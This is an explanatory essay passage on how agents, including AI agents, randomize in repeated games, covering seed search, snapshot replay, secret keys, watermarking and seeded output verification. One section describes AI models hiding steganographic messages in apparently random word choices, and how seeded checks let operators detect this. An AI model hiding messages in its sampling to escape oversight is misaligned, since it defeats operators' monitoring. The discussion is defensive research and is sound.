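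If the seed has 256 bits, a little over 256 tosses would also usually contain enough information to identify it, but Bob could not carry out the search. There are about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ possible seeds. A trillion computers, each checking a trillion seeds a second, would need about 4 × 10⁴⁵ years to check them all.

A long seed helps only if Alice draws it evenly from the whole range. If she uses the time of day in seconds, Bob has 86,400 candidates to check, however many bits she stores it in. A long seed also doesn't make up for a weak generator. Even if Alice fills the Mersenne Twister's entire state with secret random bits, Bob can solve for it after 20,000 tosses. Programs often start this generator from a 32-bit seed, and then about 40 tosses are enough.

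Alice is therefore safe only if her seed is long, secret and drawn uniformly at random, and if her generator has no shortcut that Bob's computers could exploit. Bob could also find her draw by searching for the seed, but each extra bit in the seed doubles the computation required.

### How many random bits a repeated game needs

Each player needs *n* random bits to play the equilibrium of matching pennies for *n* rounds. Budinich and Fortnow prove that if Alice has only *s* random bits, where *s* is less than *n*, and Bob has unlimited computing power, Bob can win at least *n* − *s* dollars on average.

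Bob lists all of Alice's possible seeds, crosses out those that don't fit her moves, and bets each round on the move that most of the remaining seeds would produce. If a fraction *p* of them agree on that move, he wins 2*p* − 1 dollars on average. The result of the round also tells him something about the seed. The average amount, in bits, is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

The information Bob gains in a round is 1 bit when the seeds are evenly split and 0 when they all agree. For any *p* from one half to 1, his average winnings in dollars and the information he gains in bits add up to at least 1. But he can learn only *s* bits about the seed, so over *n* rounds he must win at least *n* − *s* dollars on average.

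The table shows what this means over 1,000 rounds. The prices assume that a dollar of computing is enough to check a trillion seeds.

| Seed length | Possible seeds | Price of checking them all | Bob's minimum average winnings if checking is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 4.3 × 10⁹ | under half a cent | $968 |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | $18 million | $936 |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | $3.4 × 10²⁶ | $872 |
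| 256 bits | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | $1.2 × 10⁶⁵ | $744 |
| 1,000 bits | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ | $1.1 × 10²⁸⁹ | $0 |

With a 256-bit seed, Alice keeps only about a quarter of her money against a Bob with unlimited computing power, but if her generator is sound, she keeps practically all of it against any Bob whose computing power is limited.

Budinich and Fortnow also work out how close the players can get to equilibrium with fewer bits. If each player has 900 random bits for 1,000 rounds, both can play at random for 900 rounds and follow a fixed pattern for the last 100. Neither could then gain more than 10 cents a round on average by changing strategy. With fewer than 900 bits each, they cannot get that close.

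Far fewer random bits are enough when both players can use only efficient methods. If one-way functions exist, the players can come very close to equilibrium in a long game of *n* rounds with *n*^δ random bits each, for any δ above zero. When δ is one half, for example, a game of a million rounds would take about a thousand bits per player. If Bob had an efficient way to win money from Alice's pseudorandom moves, he could use it to tell them from random ones, which the definition of a pseudorandom generator rules out.

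The converse also holds. If one-way functions don't exist, neither do pseudorandom generators, so by Yao's theorem each player can efficiently predict the other's moves better than chance. At least one of them would then gain by switching to prediction, so the game would not be in equilibrium.

Alice can use an even shorter seed if Bob's running time has a fixed limit and hers can be longer. Under a stronger assumption about what small computations can do, the seed needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. This leaves few enough seeds that Bob could find the right one if he had more time.

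Alice also needs fewer bits if later rounds matter less to her and Bob. If each round counts 1% less than the one before, they can play forever with 917 fair tosses each. Once the tosses run out, each can follow a fixed pattern, and neither could gain more than a cent in total by exploiting the other's.

### Games that need less randomness

Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, extend these results beyond matching pennies. They measure randomness by entropy, the average uncertainty of a choice, counted in fair coin tosses. A 32-bit seed whose bits are each 1 with probability 90% has only about 15 bits of entropy. If Alice used such a seed for 1,000 rounds of matching pennies, Bob's minimum winnings would rise from $968 to about $985.

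In any repeated two-player zero-sum game, a player provably needs at least as much entropy per round on average as in a single game. Rock-paper-scissors takes about 1.58 bits a round. If the attacker gains what the airport loses, the airport guard who stands at terminal A three quarters of the time needs about 0.81 bits a day, or roughly 296 a year.

The proof relies on each player in a zero-sum game always having a strategy that guarantees the equilibrium payoff. If the players were out of equilibrium in some round, one of them could exploit this and then use that strategy for the rest of the game. The players must therefore be in equilibrium in every round, and each round uses up randomness.

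The same bound covers some games that are not zero-sum. Hubáček and colleagues give each player in matching pennies an extra option that guarantees a payoff of zero whatever the other player does. In every equilibrium of this game, each player must toss a coin in every round and earns zero on average. A player without a coin can therefore take the safe option and lose nothing. Declining the boxes serves the same purpose in the Adversarial Offer.

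In other games, a fixed amount of randomness is enough however many rounds there are. In another of their examples, the players can also cooperate or punish. If both cooperate, each gets 3. A player who shows heads or tails while the other cooperates gets 6, but nobody can get more than −3 against a player who punishes. The players can cooperate in every round except the last, when each tosses a coin. If one breaks the agreement early, the other punishes for the rest of the game. A player who cheats gains 3 once and then loses at least 3, so neither has a reason to cheat. Each player therefore needs only one random bit for the whole game.

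This equilibrium depends on a threat that the players might not carry out, because punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff by at least 3 a round compared with playing matching pennies. If only credible threats count, the players must toss a coin in every round of this game, since a single round has only one equilibrium. Hubáček and colleagues point out that players can use less randomness with credible threats when the one-shot game has two equilibria and each player's payoff differs between them.

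They also show that, if one-way functions don't exist, an efficient opponent can exploit any player who uses too few random bits in a repeated zero-sum game. The opponent plays safe while feeding the other player's moves into a learning algorithm that Naor and Rothblum published in 2006. Once the algorithm has learned enough about the hidden seed to predict a move, the opponent makes the best reply to it. The proof guarantees a gain in only one round, so the guaranteed average advantage shrinks as the game gets longer. It is an open question whether an efficient opponent could keep winning at a steady rate.

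### When randomizing has a cost

So far, a player with enough random bits could use them without lowering their payoff. Halpern and Pass consider games in which computation, including randomizing, reduces a player's payoff. In their version of rock-paper-scissors, a player loses 1 for running a program that always makes the same move and 2 for running one that randomizes. This game has no equilibrium. A player who randomizes could do at least as well against the opponent by always playing a single best reply, and would lose 1 less for computation. But if neither player randomizes, at least one of them can do better by changing moves.

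Rock-paper-scissors can also lack an equilibrium when coin tosses are free but computing time is not. Suppose each step after the first 10,000 lowers a player's payoff. No fixed number of coin tosses can give three moves exactly equal chances, because three does not divide a power of two. A player can come close by tossing twice, playing rock on two heads, paper on heads then tails and scissors on tails then heads, and starting again on two tails. The players can therefore get very close to equilibrium without reaching it. Halpern and Pass prove, however, that an equilibrium exists if randomizing is entirely free, the players choose among finitely many deterministic programs, and the payoffs are computable.

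The effort that computation takes may help explain how people play tennis. Walker and Wooders found that professional players switch the side they serve to too often for their choices to be random. Randomizing well may take some of the server's concentration, and spotting the pattern would take some of the receiver's. If the receiver could guess the side correctly with probability at most 1/2 + ε, guessing would gain at most 2ε points a serve. With ε at 1%, that is at most two points over 100 serves, so a receiver who would lose more than that through distraction would do better not to look for the pattern. The server's choices only have to look random given the effort the receiver is willing to make.

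### What physical randomness adds

A device that measures electrical noise or single photons can give Alice bits that no seed determines. Bob then has no seed to search for, so his computing power makes no difference. With 1,000 such bits, independent and evenly distributed, Alice can play 1,000 rounds without assuming that one-way functions exist.

A physical source can still be biased, and Bob can then win money without predicting any single toss. Alice also has to trust the device. Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues (2024) point out in *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* that flaws in hardware generators can leak bits to an adversary or even let the adversary control the output. Once Alice has stored 1,000 physical random bits, they are in effect a 1,000-bit seed, which Bob can replay if he obtains them.

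The usual compromise is to collect a few hundred bits from physical sources and stretch them into a longer sequence with a cryptographic generator. Alice then depends on the physical sources only for the seed, and on the generator for the sequence produced from it.

### Chance and unpredictability

An event is physically random if nothing beforehand determines its outcome. Unpredictability depends on the predictor as well as the event. A draw is unpredictable to Bob if, given what he knows and can compute, he cannot forecast it better than its known probabilities allow. His winnings depend only on whether he can predict the draw.

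The digits of pi are fixed, but they can still be used in place of a coin toss. Suppose Alice secretly picks a position in pi and shows heads if the digit there is even and tails if it is odd. Nobody has proved that even and odd digits are equally common in the long run, but they are about equally common in the digits computed so far. If Bob cannot guess the position, the digit is as good as a fair toss for one round. It could also replace the physical coin in Death in Damascus, as long as Death could not replay the step that picks the position.

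The method gets worse if Alice keeps using it. If she reads off one digit after another, starting somewhere in the first trillion, her secret position is a seed of about 40 bits. After 40 rounds or a few more, Bob can search the trillion digits for the pattern and find her place if he suspects the method. A 77-digit starting position, equivalent to a 256-bit seed, would make his search hopeless, but Alice could not compute her own moves, because with known methods the work of computing a digit grows at least in proportion to its position. Bob can search about as far as Alice can compute. With a cryptographic generator, anyone who has the seed can compute the output quickly, while the work of searching for the seed doubles with every extra bit.

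A physically random draw can still be predictable. If Alice bases her move on a real coin she tossed yesterday and Bob has seen her note of the result, he can predict the move perfectly.

The best argument for physical randomness is that Alice may be wrong about Bob's abilities. If he has found an unpublished way to break her generator, he can predict her moves even though they look random to everyone else. A good physical source removes that risk, but she then has to know that the source is good.

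### Certified randomness

Alice cannot tell whether bits are physically random by testing them, because the output of a good pseudorandom generator would pass the same tests. If she buys bits from a company, it could send her the output of such a generator and sell the seed to Bob. Certified randomness is a way to check the source of the bits.

Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues (2025), in *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*, obtained certified randomness from a quantum computer that they used over the internet and did not have to trust. They sent it random quantum circuits, which are short quantum programs, and requested one 56-bit output from each, which a quantum computer produces by a random measurement. Each output took 2.15 seconds on average, whereas the team estimated that the supercomputer Frontier would need about 100 seconds to simulate one circuit exactly.

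They then used four supercomputers to check 1,522 of the 30,010 answers. The check gives a score of about 1 for a perfect quantum computer and about 0 for answers unrelated to the circuits. The machine scored 0.32, just above their pass mark of 0.3. At Frontier's speed, simulating those 1,522 circuits would take about 42 hours.

Liu and colleagues calculated from the speed and the score that at least 1,297 of the answers must have come from a quantum computer, even if a cheating company had four times Frontier's computing power. They certified 71,313 bits of entropy and extracted 71,273 nearly uniform bits, at about one bit a second.

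The guarantee holds only against a cheat who mixes real quantum answers with simulated ones and has no better simulation method than the researchers do. It also allows a one-in-a-million chance of error. At that error level, the researchers could not certify any randomness against a cheat with six times the computing power of the Frontier supercomputer. They conclude that the slow rate, the error level and the assumptions rule out immediate practical use.

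The scheme also needs some initial randomness. Liu and colleagues generated their circuits from a private 32-bit seed. If the company knew the seed beforehand, it could simulate the circuits before receiving them and send answers that contained no new randomness. The company could easily find a seed this short by search once the first circuits arrived, but it would still have to simulate each later circuit in time to answer.

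Kavuri and colleagues certify randomness without assuming any limit on an adversary's computing power. They send pairs of entangled photons to two stations about 110 metres apart. While the photons are in flight, a random device at each station chooses how to measure the one arriving there. Each station records its result before light could carry the other station's choice to it. If the results had been fixed in advance, they could agree only up to a limit set by Bell's inequality. The measured agreement exceeds that limit, so the results were not fixed in advance.

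Each run collects 15 million trials in about a minute. The raw results are heavily biased, so the researchers process them into 512 bits that are almost perfectly uniform, with an error bound of 2⁻⁶⁴. In the first 40 days, 7,434 of 7,454 attempts succeeded. The researchers assume that signals cannot travel faster than light, that the measurement choices are independent of the photon equipment, that the timings and distances are accurate, and that the recording devices are reliable and secure.

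This service publishes its bits and keeps linked records at several independent organisations, so anyone can check that nobody altered the data or chose the result. A lottery needs this kind of check. But Bob can read the bits as soon as Alice can, so they help her only if he has to commit to his move before they appear. The bits in Liu and colleagues' experiment aren't secret either, because the company that runs the quantum computer sees every raw answer. Certification shows that the bits did not exist before the run, but Alice still has to keep them from Bob until he has moved.

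## Secret keys and fresh randomness when someone holds a copy

Suppose Bob copies Alice's entire program while it is running. Even if her generator is sound and her seed is too long to find by searching, the copy may contain the seed. Alice needs to compute her draws from a secret key, a random number that she knows and Bob does not. Whether the key stays secret depends on where she keeps it and when Bob made his copy.

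### Where the key is

If the key is in the program's memory, Bob's copy includes it, and he can replay her draws. Encrypting the key in memory doesn't help, because the program must also hold whatever it needs to decrypt the key.

Alice's owner could instead keep the key in a separate device, such as a security chip, that computes the draws and never releases the key. Alice sends it a message such as "round 12", and it returns heads or tails. The device uses a pseudorandom function, a keyed procedure that always gives the same output for the same message. To anyone without the key, its outputs for different messages look like independent coin tosses. If Bob's copy can reach the device, it can send "round 12" a minute before Alice does and get the same result, so Bob can win every round without learning the key.

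The owner could set the device to process each message only once. If Bob queried it first, he would use up the result, but Alice would find out that someone had already sent the message. The owner could also have the device check who is asking, but a check of the program's code cannot tell Alice from an exact copy. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that deliberately uses this kind of code check. It releases the pieces of a decryption key only to protected hardware that proves which code it is running, so that other people can rerun a computation and check it. To shut out a copy, the device has to test for something that the copy lacks, such as a physical connection to Alice's machine.

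If the device's output is independent of the copy, Bob knows only Alice's probabilities, so he breaks even against a fair coin. But Alice must still use the device. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, some models stopped using an external randomizer as their own prize rose. An opponent can exploit the resulting bias even if the key stays secret.

Finally, the device might have no key and read a new physical bit for every request. Bob can query his copy as often as he likes, but its bits are independent of Alice's.

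| Source of Alice's fair draws | What Bob's copy gets | Alice's average loss per round |
|---|---|---|
| Key in the copied memory | Her draw | $1 |
| Key in a device that the copy can query | Her draw | $1 |
| Key in a device that the copy cannot query | Only her probabilities | $0 |
| New physical bits after the copy | An unrelated draw | $0 |

### When Bob made the copy

Fresh bits protect Alice only against copies that Bob made before the bits arrived. Suppose she plays one $1 round a minute, and Bob copies her once a day at a random moment. If she never changes her key, a single copy lets him win every later round, or $1,440 a day. If she replaces the key with fresh bits every hour, his copy works until the next replacement, on average half an hour later, so he wins about $30 a day. If she replaces the key every round, he has to copy her between the arrival of the new bits and her move.

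The new bits also have to be added in large batches. Suppose Alice mixes 10 fresh bits into her old key, plays 20 rounds and mixes in 10 more. Bob has the old key, so there are only 1,024 possible new ones. After ten rounds or a few more he knows which is right, so he has her key again before she adds the next batch. If she saves up 128 fresh bits and mixes them in all at once, he can no longer search through the possibilities. But while she saves them up, she is still playing from a key that Bob has.

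The current time is a poor substitute for fresh random bits. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, researchers told Google's Gemini models to seed their code with the current time. Gemini 3 Pro usually did so, and two older models did not always comply. They expect that several draws made at the same moment would still favour certain numbers. Bob can also set the clock on his copy to any time he wants to try, so a clock reading taken after the copy was made only defeats a replay that ignores the time.

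### Machines that restart from a snapshot

Cryptographers met this problem in virtual machines, simulated computers that run as programs on real ones. An operator can save a snapshot of a virtual machine, including its working memory, and start it from that point repeatedly. Ristenpart and Yilek's 2010 paper *When Good Randomness Goes Bad* showed that popular software repeated its random numbers after such a restart.

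Ristenpart and Yilek first tested web browsers. To open a secure connection, a browser commonly picked a random secret and sent it, encrypted, to the website, and both sides derived their encryption keys from it. The researchers loaded a browser, saved a snapshot, visited one server, restored the snapshot and visited another. Firefox sent both servers the same secret in all three trials, on Windows and on Linux, so the owner of one site could have read the user's traffic with the other. Firefox mixed new randomness into its generator every 100 mouse events, so moving the mouse 100 pixels after the snapshot was restored was enough to prevent the repeat.

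Web servers faced a greater risk. The Apache server signed part of each connection with a long-lived secret key using DSA, a signature method that needs a new random number for every signature. If the server signs two different messages with the same random number, an attacker has two equations in two unknowns, the random number and the key, and can solve for the key and impersonate the server.

Apache did add data to its generator before each connection, but by default this was only the time, the process number and some memory contents. After a restart, all of these could be the same as before. Ristenpart and Yilek restored a server five times for each configuration and compared the ten possible pairs of trials. With VirtualBox, both trials in all ten pairs used the same random number for signing. Correcting the machine's clock after a restart did not prevent this, because the server often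 accepted connections before the clock was corrected. With VMware, the trials used the same number in zero to six of the ten pairs.

Taking new randomness from the operating system just before using it may not help, because restoring a snapshot also resets the operating system's generator. *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (2014) found cases in which the Linux generator produced exactly the same bits each time it resumed from the same snapshot. Linux held back new inputs until it had collected enough of them. This is the right defence against an attacker who guesses them in small portions, but it meant that for a period after each restart, no new input affected the output. Ristenpart and Yilek thought it would generally be better to connect the virtual machine to a hardware source or another source outside it.

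Newer virtual-machine software can signal to the restored system that a restart has happened, and the system can then reseed its random number generator. This helps against accidents but not against a Bob who runs the virtual machine himself, because he can leave the signal out.

Alice's operator could make the same mistake without any attack. Suppose the operator starts a hundred copies of Alice from one snapshot to save time, and each plays a different opponent. If the copies all receive the same inputs, they make the same draws, and anyone who has watched one can beat the others.

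Ristenpart and Yilek distinguish between random numbers that are reused, predictable, or exposed, meaning that an attacker learns them only after they are used. Exposure is serious for encryption, because an attacker who recorded the encrypted messages may then be able to read them. But in matching pennies, Alice loses nothing if Bob learns her random number after the round, as long as it doesn't help him predict her next number.

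### Draws computed from a key and the messages received

Ristenpart and Yilek also proposed limiting the damage with a method they call hedging. Before a program uses a random number *R*, it uses a keyed hash function to scramble *R* together with all the other inputs to the operation. If *R* repeats but the message to be signed is different, the scrambled numbers look unrelated. For digital signatures, the method works even if an attacker chooses *R*, because the inputs include the secret signing key. Nobody else has to change their software. Ristenpart and Yilek built hedging into OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, and found that it added very little running time.

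The idea of computing random draws from a key and the incoming messages goes back at least to *Resettable Zero-Knowledge* (Canetti, Goldreich and colleagues, 2000). A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The prover has to toss coins, and Canetti and colleagues asked what happens if the verifier can reset the prover and make it reuse the same coins. This mattered in practice because provers were often smart cards, and a thief could reset an ordinary smart card by cutting its power.

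Suppose Alice wants to prove that some whole number's square leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. She knows that 10 works, since 10² is 100, but she wants to keep it secret. She picks a random number, say 4, and sends the verifier its square, 16. The verifier then asks for either her random number or its product with the secret. If asked for the random number, she sends 4, and the verifier checks that 4² is 16. If asked for the product, she sends 40, and the verifier checks that 40² and 23 × 16 leave the same remainder, 60. Either answer alone reveals nothing about the secret. But a verifier who resets Alice, so that she picks 4 again, can ask for the other answer and divide 40 by 4 to get 10.

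Canetti and colleagues fixed this by having the prover keep one random key and compute its later "random" choices with a pseudorandom function of the verifier's messages. In the example, Alice picks her random number before the verifier asks its question, so the number cannot depend on the question. Canetti and colleagues therefore started from a proof in which the verifier first commits to its questions. A verifier who resets the prover and commits to the same questions sees the same conversation again and learns nothing new. If the verifier commits to different questions, the prover makes choices that look independent of the earlier ones.

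This method protects a secret but doesn't stop Bob from predicting Alice's moves. If Alice computes each move in matching pennies from a key and everything she has received so far, Bob can see her next move, reset her, and send the same messages to get the same move again. He gets an unrelated move only if he changes a message. A repeated answer does no harm in a proof, but in this game it lets Bob win. To prevent this, at least one input must be something Bob cannot supply in advance.

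### Hiding the key inside scrambled code

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but is very hard to read. Suppose Alice's owner obfuscates her program perfectly, so that Bob can run his copy but learn nothing about its inner workings, including the key. Bob still wins every round, because he needs only the draw for one particular input, and the obfuscated program must give the same draw as the original for that input.

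Bob would have more trouble with a program that ran only once. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum proposed such one-time programs in 2008. Anyone can copy ordinary software and run it again, so their design relies on a memory device that stores two strings, gives out whichever one the user asks for and then destroys itself. Given such devices and one-way functions, they could turn any program into a one-time program. *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited* (Gupte, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the scheme is only as secure as the hardware, and a determined attacker may find a way to read both strings.

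A one-time program would not protect Alice if her key were inside it, because Bob would use his single run on the next round's input and learn her draw. The program also has to make a new random choice when it runs.

### Quantum programs that run once

Quantum physics offers another route, because nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. One might therefore store a program in a quantum state that is destroyed when the program runs. This cannot work for a deterministic program, because reading a result that was certain does not disturb the state. The user can note the answer, run the computation backwards to restore the state, and start again with another input. A randomized program is more promising, since reading one of many possible results destroys the others.

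In the construction by Gupte and colleagues, the user gets a quantum token along with the program. The user picks an input and measures the token to produce a random string tied to that input. The program then computes its result from the input and the string. The measurement uses up the token, so the user cannot get a valid string for a second input. *Quantum One-Time Protection of any Randomized Algorithm* (2024) describes a similar scheme. Its obfuscated program runs only on an input that carries a one-time authentication, and it hashes the input and the authentication to get its random numbers.

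How much such a program protects depends on the definition. The strictest definition lets the user do nothing except run the program once. Anne Broadbent, Gus Gutoski and Douglas Stebila proved in 2013 that no program can meet it unless a single run already reveals essentially the whole function. Gupte and colleagues use a weaker definition, which allows one informative run and any number of runs that reveal nothing new. *Query-Limited RAM Programs and their Applications* (2026) uses the same definition.

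The positive results also need strong assumptions. Gupte and colleagues can protect any randomized function that uses enough random bits, but only in a model where everyone can query the scrambled part of the program and nobody can look inside it. For programs that people could actually hand over, they have a proof for one family of keyed pseudorandom functions, which assumes, among other things, a powerful kind of obfuscation that resists quantum computers. They show that some randomized functions cannot be protected at all once users have the code. They also describe functions whose output looks highly random after one query but whose one-time programs leak everything. *On Best-Possible One-Time Programs* (2026) adds an impossibility result for compilers meant to protect each function as well as any method could.

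Alice doesn't need all this for matching pennies. Bob's one run would give him a sample from her probabilities, and he would learn nothing from it about her own draw, but an ordinary physical coin would keep her draw hidden too. The extra benefit is that Bob cannot run the program a hundred times to measure her probabilities, which matters if she isn't playing the best mix. But this protection is weakest when her mix is most lopsided, which is when he would gain most from knowing it. If she shows heads 99% of the time, reading the result hardly disturbs the state, so Bob can often undo the run and try again.

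### When the host holds the key

Many agents run on someone else's computers. The host can copy an agent's memory at any time, including just after the fresh bits arrive, so none of the defences against Bob work if Bob is the host or bribes one of its employees.

The host of a language model may need to keep very little. *Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think* (2026) describes a system that speeds up a model by drafting tokens in advance and then verifying them. The system computes each random number from the request's seed and the token's position in the text, so machines working on different parts of the job can produce the same numbers without storing or exchanging them. Someone who replays the text also avoids being one step off in the random sequence.

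Some developers also have reason to keep a key for watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in their model's text so that they can recognise it. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, describes a watermarking scheme by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. For every token that could come next, a pseudorandom function turns a secret key, the last few tokens and the candidate into a number *r* between 0 and 1. The program then picks the token with the largest *r*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gave it.

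Suppose "stay" has a probability of 0.73 and gets the number 0.40, and "flee" has a probability of 0.27 and gets 0.80. The values are 0.29 and 0.44, so the program writes "flee". Over many different contexts it still writes "stay" 73% of the time. To test a text, the developer recomputes *r* for each token in it and adds up ln(1/(1 − *r*)). Text from another source averages 1 per token. If every token were a fifty-fifty choice, watermarked text would average 1.5, so after 100 tokens it would total about 150, compared with about 100 for other text, a difference of five standard deviations.

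*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, by Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir, treats text as a string of bits and uses a secret key to compute the numbers that decide each bit. Nobody without the key can feasibly tell the result from the model's ordinary output. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) states this requirement formally, using the definition of a pseudorandom generator with that ordinary output in place of coin tosses.

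An agent that runs on such a model looks random to every opponent except one who has the key. Someone who has the key, the model and the text so far can compute the numbers for the next token before the agent writes it. Alice could pass every test of randomness and still lose every round to her own developer, who has the key. She would be safe if her moves came from a device the developer cannot reach, but the developer may also control which devices she can use.

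### A password that only the copies share

A secret shared by all of an agent's copies can help them coordinate. Suppose two copies of Alice, in separate rooms, each show one side of a coin. They win if the sides match and Bob doesn't guess which side they show. If each copy tosses her own coin, they match only half the time. If both compute the toss from the same secret key and the round number, they always match, and Bob guesses right only half the time unless he has the key or a copy of Alice.

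Participants in an online discussion of decision theory proposed using a secret key in a harder problem. A predictor copies an agent and runs it many times to find out how often it gives each answer. It does the same with an agent that follows a rival theory, and it punishes the first agent if the two sets of frequencies match closely. If both agents choose evenly at random, they match. The proposal was that the agent's programmer give it a random "password" before the predictor copies it. Only the agent and its copies would have access to the password. With ten possible answers, the password might lead every copy of the agent to answer 7, while a different password led every copy of the rival to answer 3. The two would then match only one time in ten.

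One participant objected that allowing a password defeats the purpose of having a predictor. The proposer replied that the aim was to find a decision theory that does best on as wide a natural class of problems as possible. CDT does best where the payoff depends only on the act. Allowing a password still leaves a much wider class, which includes Newcomb's problem.

The reply is right about Newcomb's problem. An agent that wants the million takes only the opaque box whatever its password is, and the predictor forecasts this as easily as before. The password also hides less than the objection implies. The predictor cannot read the password, but it runs copies of the agent that contain it, so it sees which answer the agent will give. The password helps only because the punishment depends on a comparison with a rival agent. If the seller in the Adversarial Offer ran such a copy, she would see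 which box it took and leave that box empty.

### Draws that a partner can check

If only Alice can reproduce her draws, nobody else can check them. A partner, unlike Bob, might have a legitimate reason to. Suppose Alice and Carol are agents, and Alice inspects shipments at a port, including those Carol sends. They have agreed that Alice will open one shipment in eight at random. Carol must not know in advance which ones, but she wants to be sure that Alice is not singling her out.

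Counting the inspections helps only a little. Alice should open about 10 of Carol's next 80 shipments. Carol would have good reason to complain if Alice opened 20, but 13 would be quite normal.

Commit-then-reveal is a better check. Alice picks a secret number, say 7, adds a long random string, and uses a hash function to compute a fingerprint of the two, which she publishes. Nobody can feasibly find another number with the same fingerprint, so Alice cannot change hers later. Without the random string, Carol could find Alice's number by computing the fingerprints of all the likely numbers and comparing them. Carol then announces her own number, say 8. The sum, 15, becomes the seed for the toy generator from the first section, which gives 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1 and so on. If Alice opens a shipment whenever the number is 0 or 1, she opens the third and the tenth. After the sixteenth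 shipment she reveals the 7 and the random string, and Carol recomputes the fingerprint, the seed and the generator's output.

Neither could steer the result, because Alice fixed her number before she knew Carol's, and Carol chose hers without knowing Alice's. A real system would use a cryptographic generator and numbers too long to guess. It would also need a rule for when Alice refuses to reveal her number, which she would be tempted to do if she had cheated.

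Carol has to wait until the end to check, and by then Alice has used up her secret. A verifiable random function, which Silvio Micali, Michael Rabin and Salil Vadhan introduced in 1999, lets Carol check each output right away. Alice holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. For each input, the secret key yields exactly one random-looking output and a short proof that the output is correct. Anyone with the public key can check the proof, but the public key does not help them compute the output.

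Suppose Carol gives each shipment a reference number after Alice has published her key. Alice feeds the number in and gets 0.04, which is below one eighth, so she opens the shipment and sends Carol the output and the proof. Carol can check them at once but still cannot predict whether Alice will open the next shipment. If Alice knew the reference numbers before publishing her key, she could try different keys until she found one that gave her the inspections she wanted.

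*Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) separates checking from predicting in much the same way. Its watermarking scheme signs one part of a text and hides the signature in the random choices that produce the next part. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the secret key can make it.

When several parties are involved, all of them can contribute to the seed. In *VeriLLM* (2025), a scheme for checking work that several computers share, each computer first publishes a fingerprint of its intermediate results. A hash of all the fingerprints then decides which results the others will inspect. The paper proves that nobody can predict the selection when publishing a fingerprint, provided that the seed is generated only after all the fingerprints are published. In practice, if the last computer to publish has seen the others' fingerprints,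 it can compute the seed for several versions of its own and publish the one that gives the most favorable selection.

A partner may also want to know that a draw is recent. In *Verifiable Random Sampling* (2026), the party checking a sample can require that it was drawn at or after a particular block, which serves as a date stamp. The same kind of condition could show that Alice's random bits are newer than any copy of her made before that block.

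### Checking a model's output against its seed

Researchers have begun to apply such methods to language models. A provider can save money by storing a model's weights less precisely, so customers want to know that it ran the model they paid for. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) check this by recomputing the output with the same seed. Rounding noise prevents an exact match, so they measure how far each token is from the one the checker would have picked.

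In the example from the section on language models, the seed's noise raised the score of "flee" to 2.03 and lowered that of "stay" to 1.81. A checker with the same seed therefore expects "flee". If the provider reports "stay", the gap is 0.22, far more than a rounding error of 0.01 could explain. If the scores had been 2.030 and 2.029, rounding could have caused the mismatch. Karvonen and colleagues average such gaps over many tokens.

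When the provider and checker used the same seed, more than 98% of their tokens matched. The check detected a wrong seed or very coarse weights (4 bits instead of 16) within about 100 to 500 tokens, but needed thousands to detect subtler changes. Tests that don't use the seed are easier to fool. One common test measures how probable the reported tokens are under the correct model, and a provider with coarse weights could pass it by adjusting the temperature. This adjustment did not work against the seeded check.

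Karvonen and colleagues suggest using the seed to detect steganography, meaning messages hidden in apparently random word choices, because the seed leaves the provider so little freedom. A model with secret draws could hide such messages more easily, so operators have a reason to insist on reproducible draws even when these make an agent easier to predict.

The check needs the model's weights, the exact sampling procedure and the seed. Outsiders can therefore use it on open models, but only the provider can use it on a model with private weights. At temperature 0 the check doesn't need a seed, but a dishonest provider could run the proper model for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest.

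Alves and colleagues, who work for the company that runs EigenAI, aim for exact reproduction instead. The customer's signed request fixes the software, the type of chip and the seed. The operator runs the model and publishes an encrypted log and a signed receipt with fingerprints of the request and the answer. If anyone challenges the result within a limited time, a committee reruns the request inside protected hardware and compares the answers byte by byte. The operator's answer stands if at least two thirds of the votes confirm it. Otherwise, the operator loses money it has deposited. The scheme assumes that holders of at least two thirds of the deposits are honest and that nobody has broken into the protected hardware.

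Alves and colleagues list trading bots among the agents that would benefit. A trader wants the bot's decisions to stay secret until the trade and be accountable afterward. The published log is encrypted, but the operator needs the seed to run the request, so it could work out what the bot will do and trade first. A customer who chooses the seed has a similar advantage over anyone trading against the bot.

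A recorded seed also doesn't show that whoever chose it chose fairly. Suppose an agent should flee 27% of the time, but its provider wants it to flee this time. The provider can try seeds until one gives "flee", which takes fewer than four attempts on average, and every later check will confirm that the output follows from the seed. The agent's partner can prevent this by contributing to the seed, as Carol did, after the provider has committed to its share. If the provider reveals its share only after the agent has acted, a rival who copied the agent without that share cannot use the seed to predict the choice.

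## Predictors that respond to probabilities or punish randomizing

Suppose Alice randomizes with a physical coin that no copy of her can reproduce, so a predictor can learn at most the probability she gives to each action. This protects her in matching pennies, because Bob gains no advantage from knowing that she plays fifty-fifty. Other predictors respond to the probabilities themselves, and whether the coin still helps her depends on how they respond.

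### Randomizing in Newcomb's problem

The forum post *Cheating Omega* proposes a way to earn slightly more than $1,000,000 on average in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor is often called Omega. The player commits in advance to toss a quantum coin twice after the boxes are in place, and to take both boxes only if both tosses come up tails. Omega cannot foresee the tosses. To be right as often as possible, it should predict the more likely action, taking one box, and put the million in the opaque box. The player then gets $1,000,000 three times in four and $1,001,000 one time in four, an average of $1,000,250.

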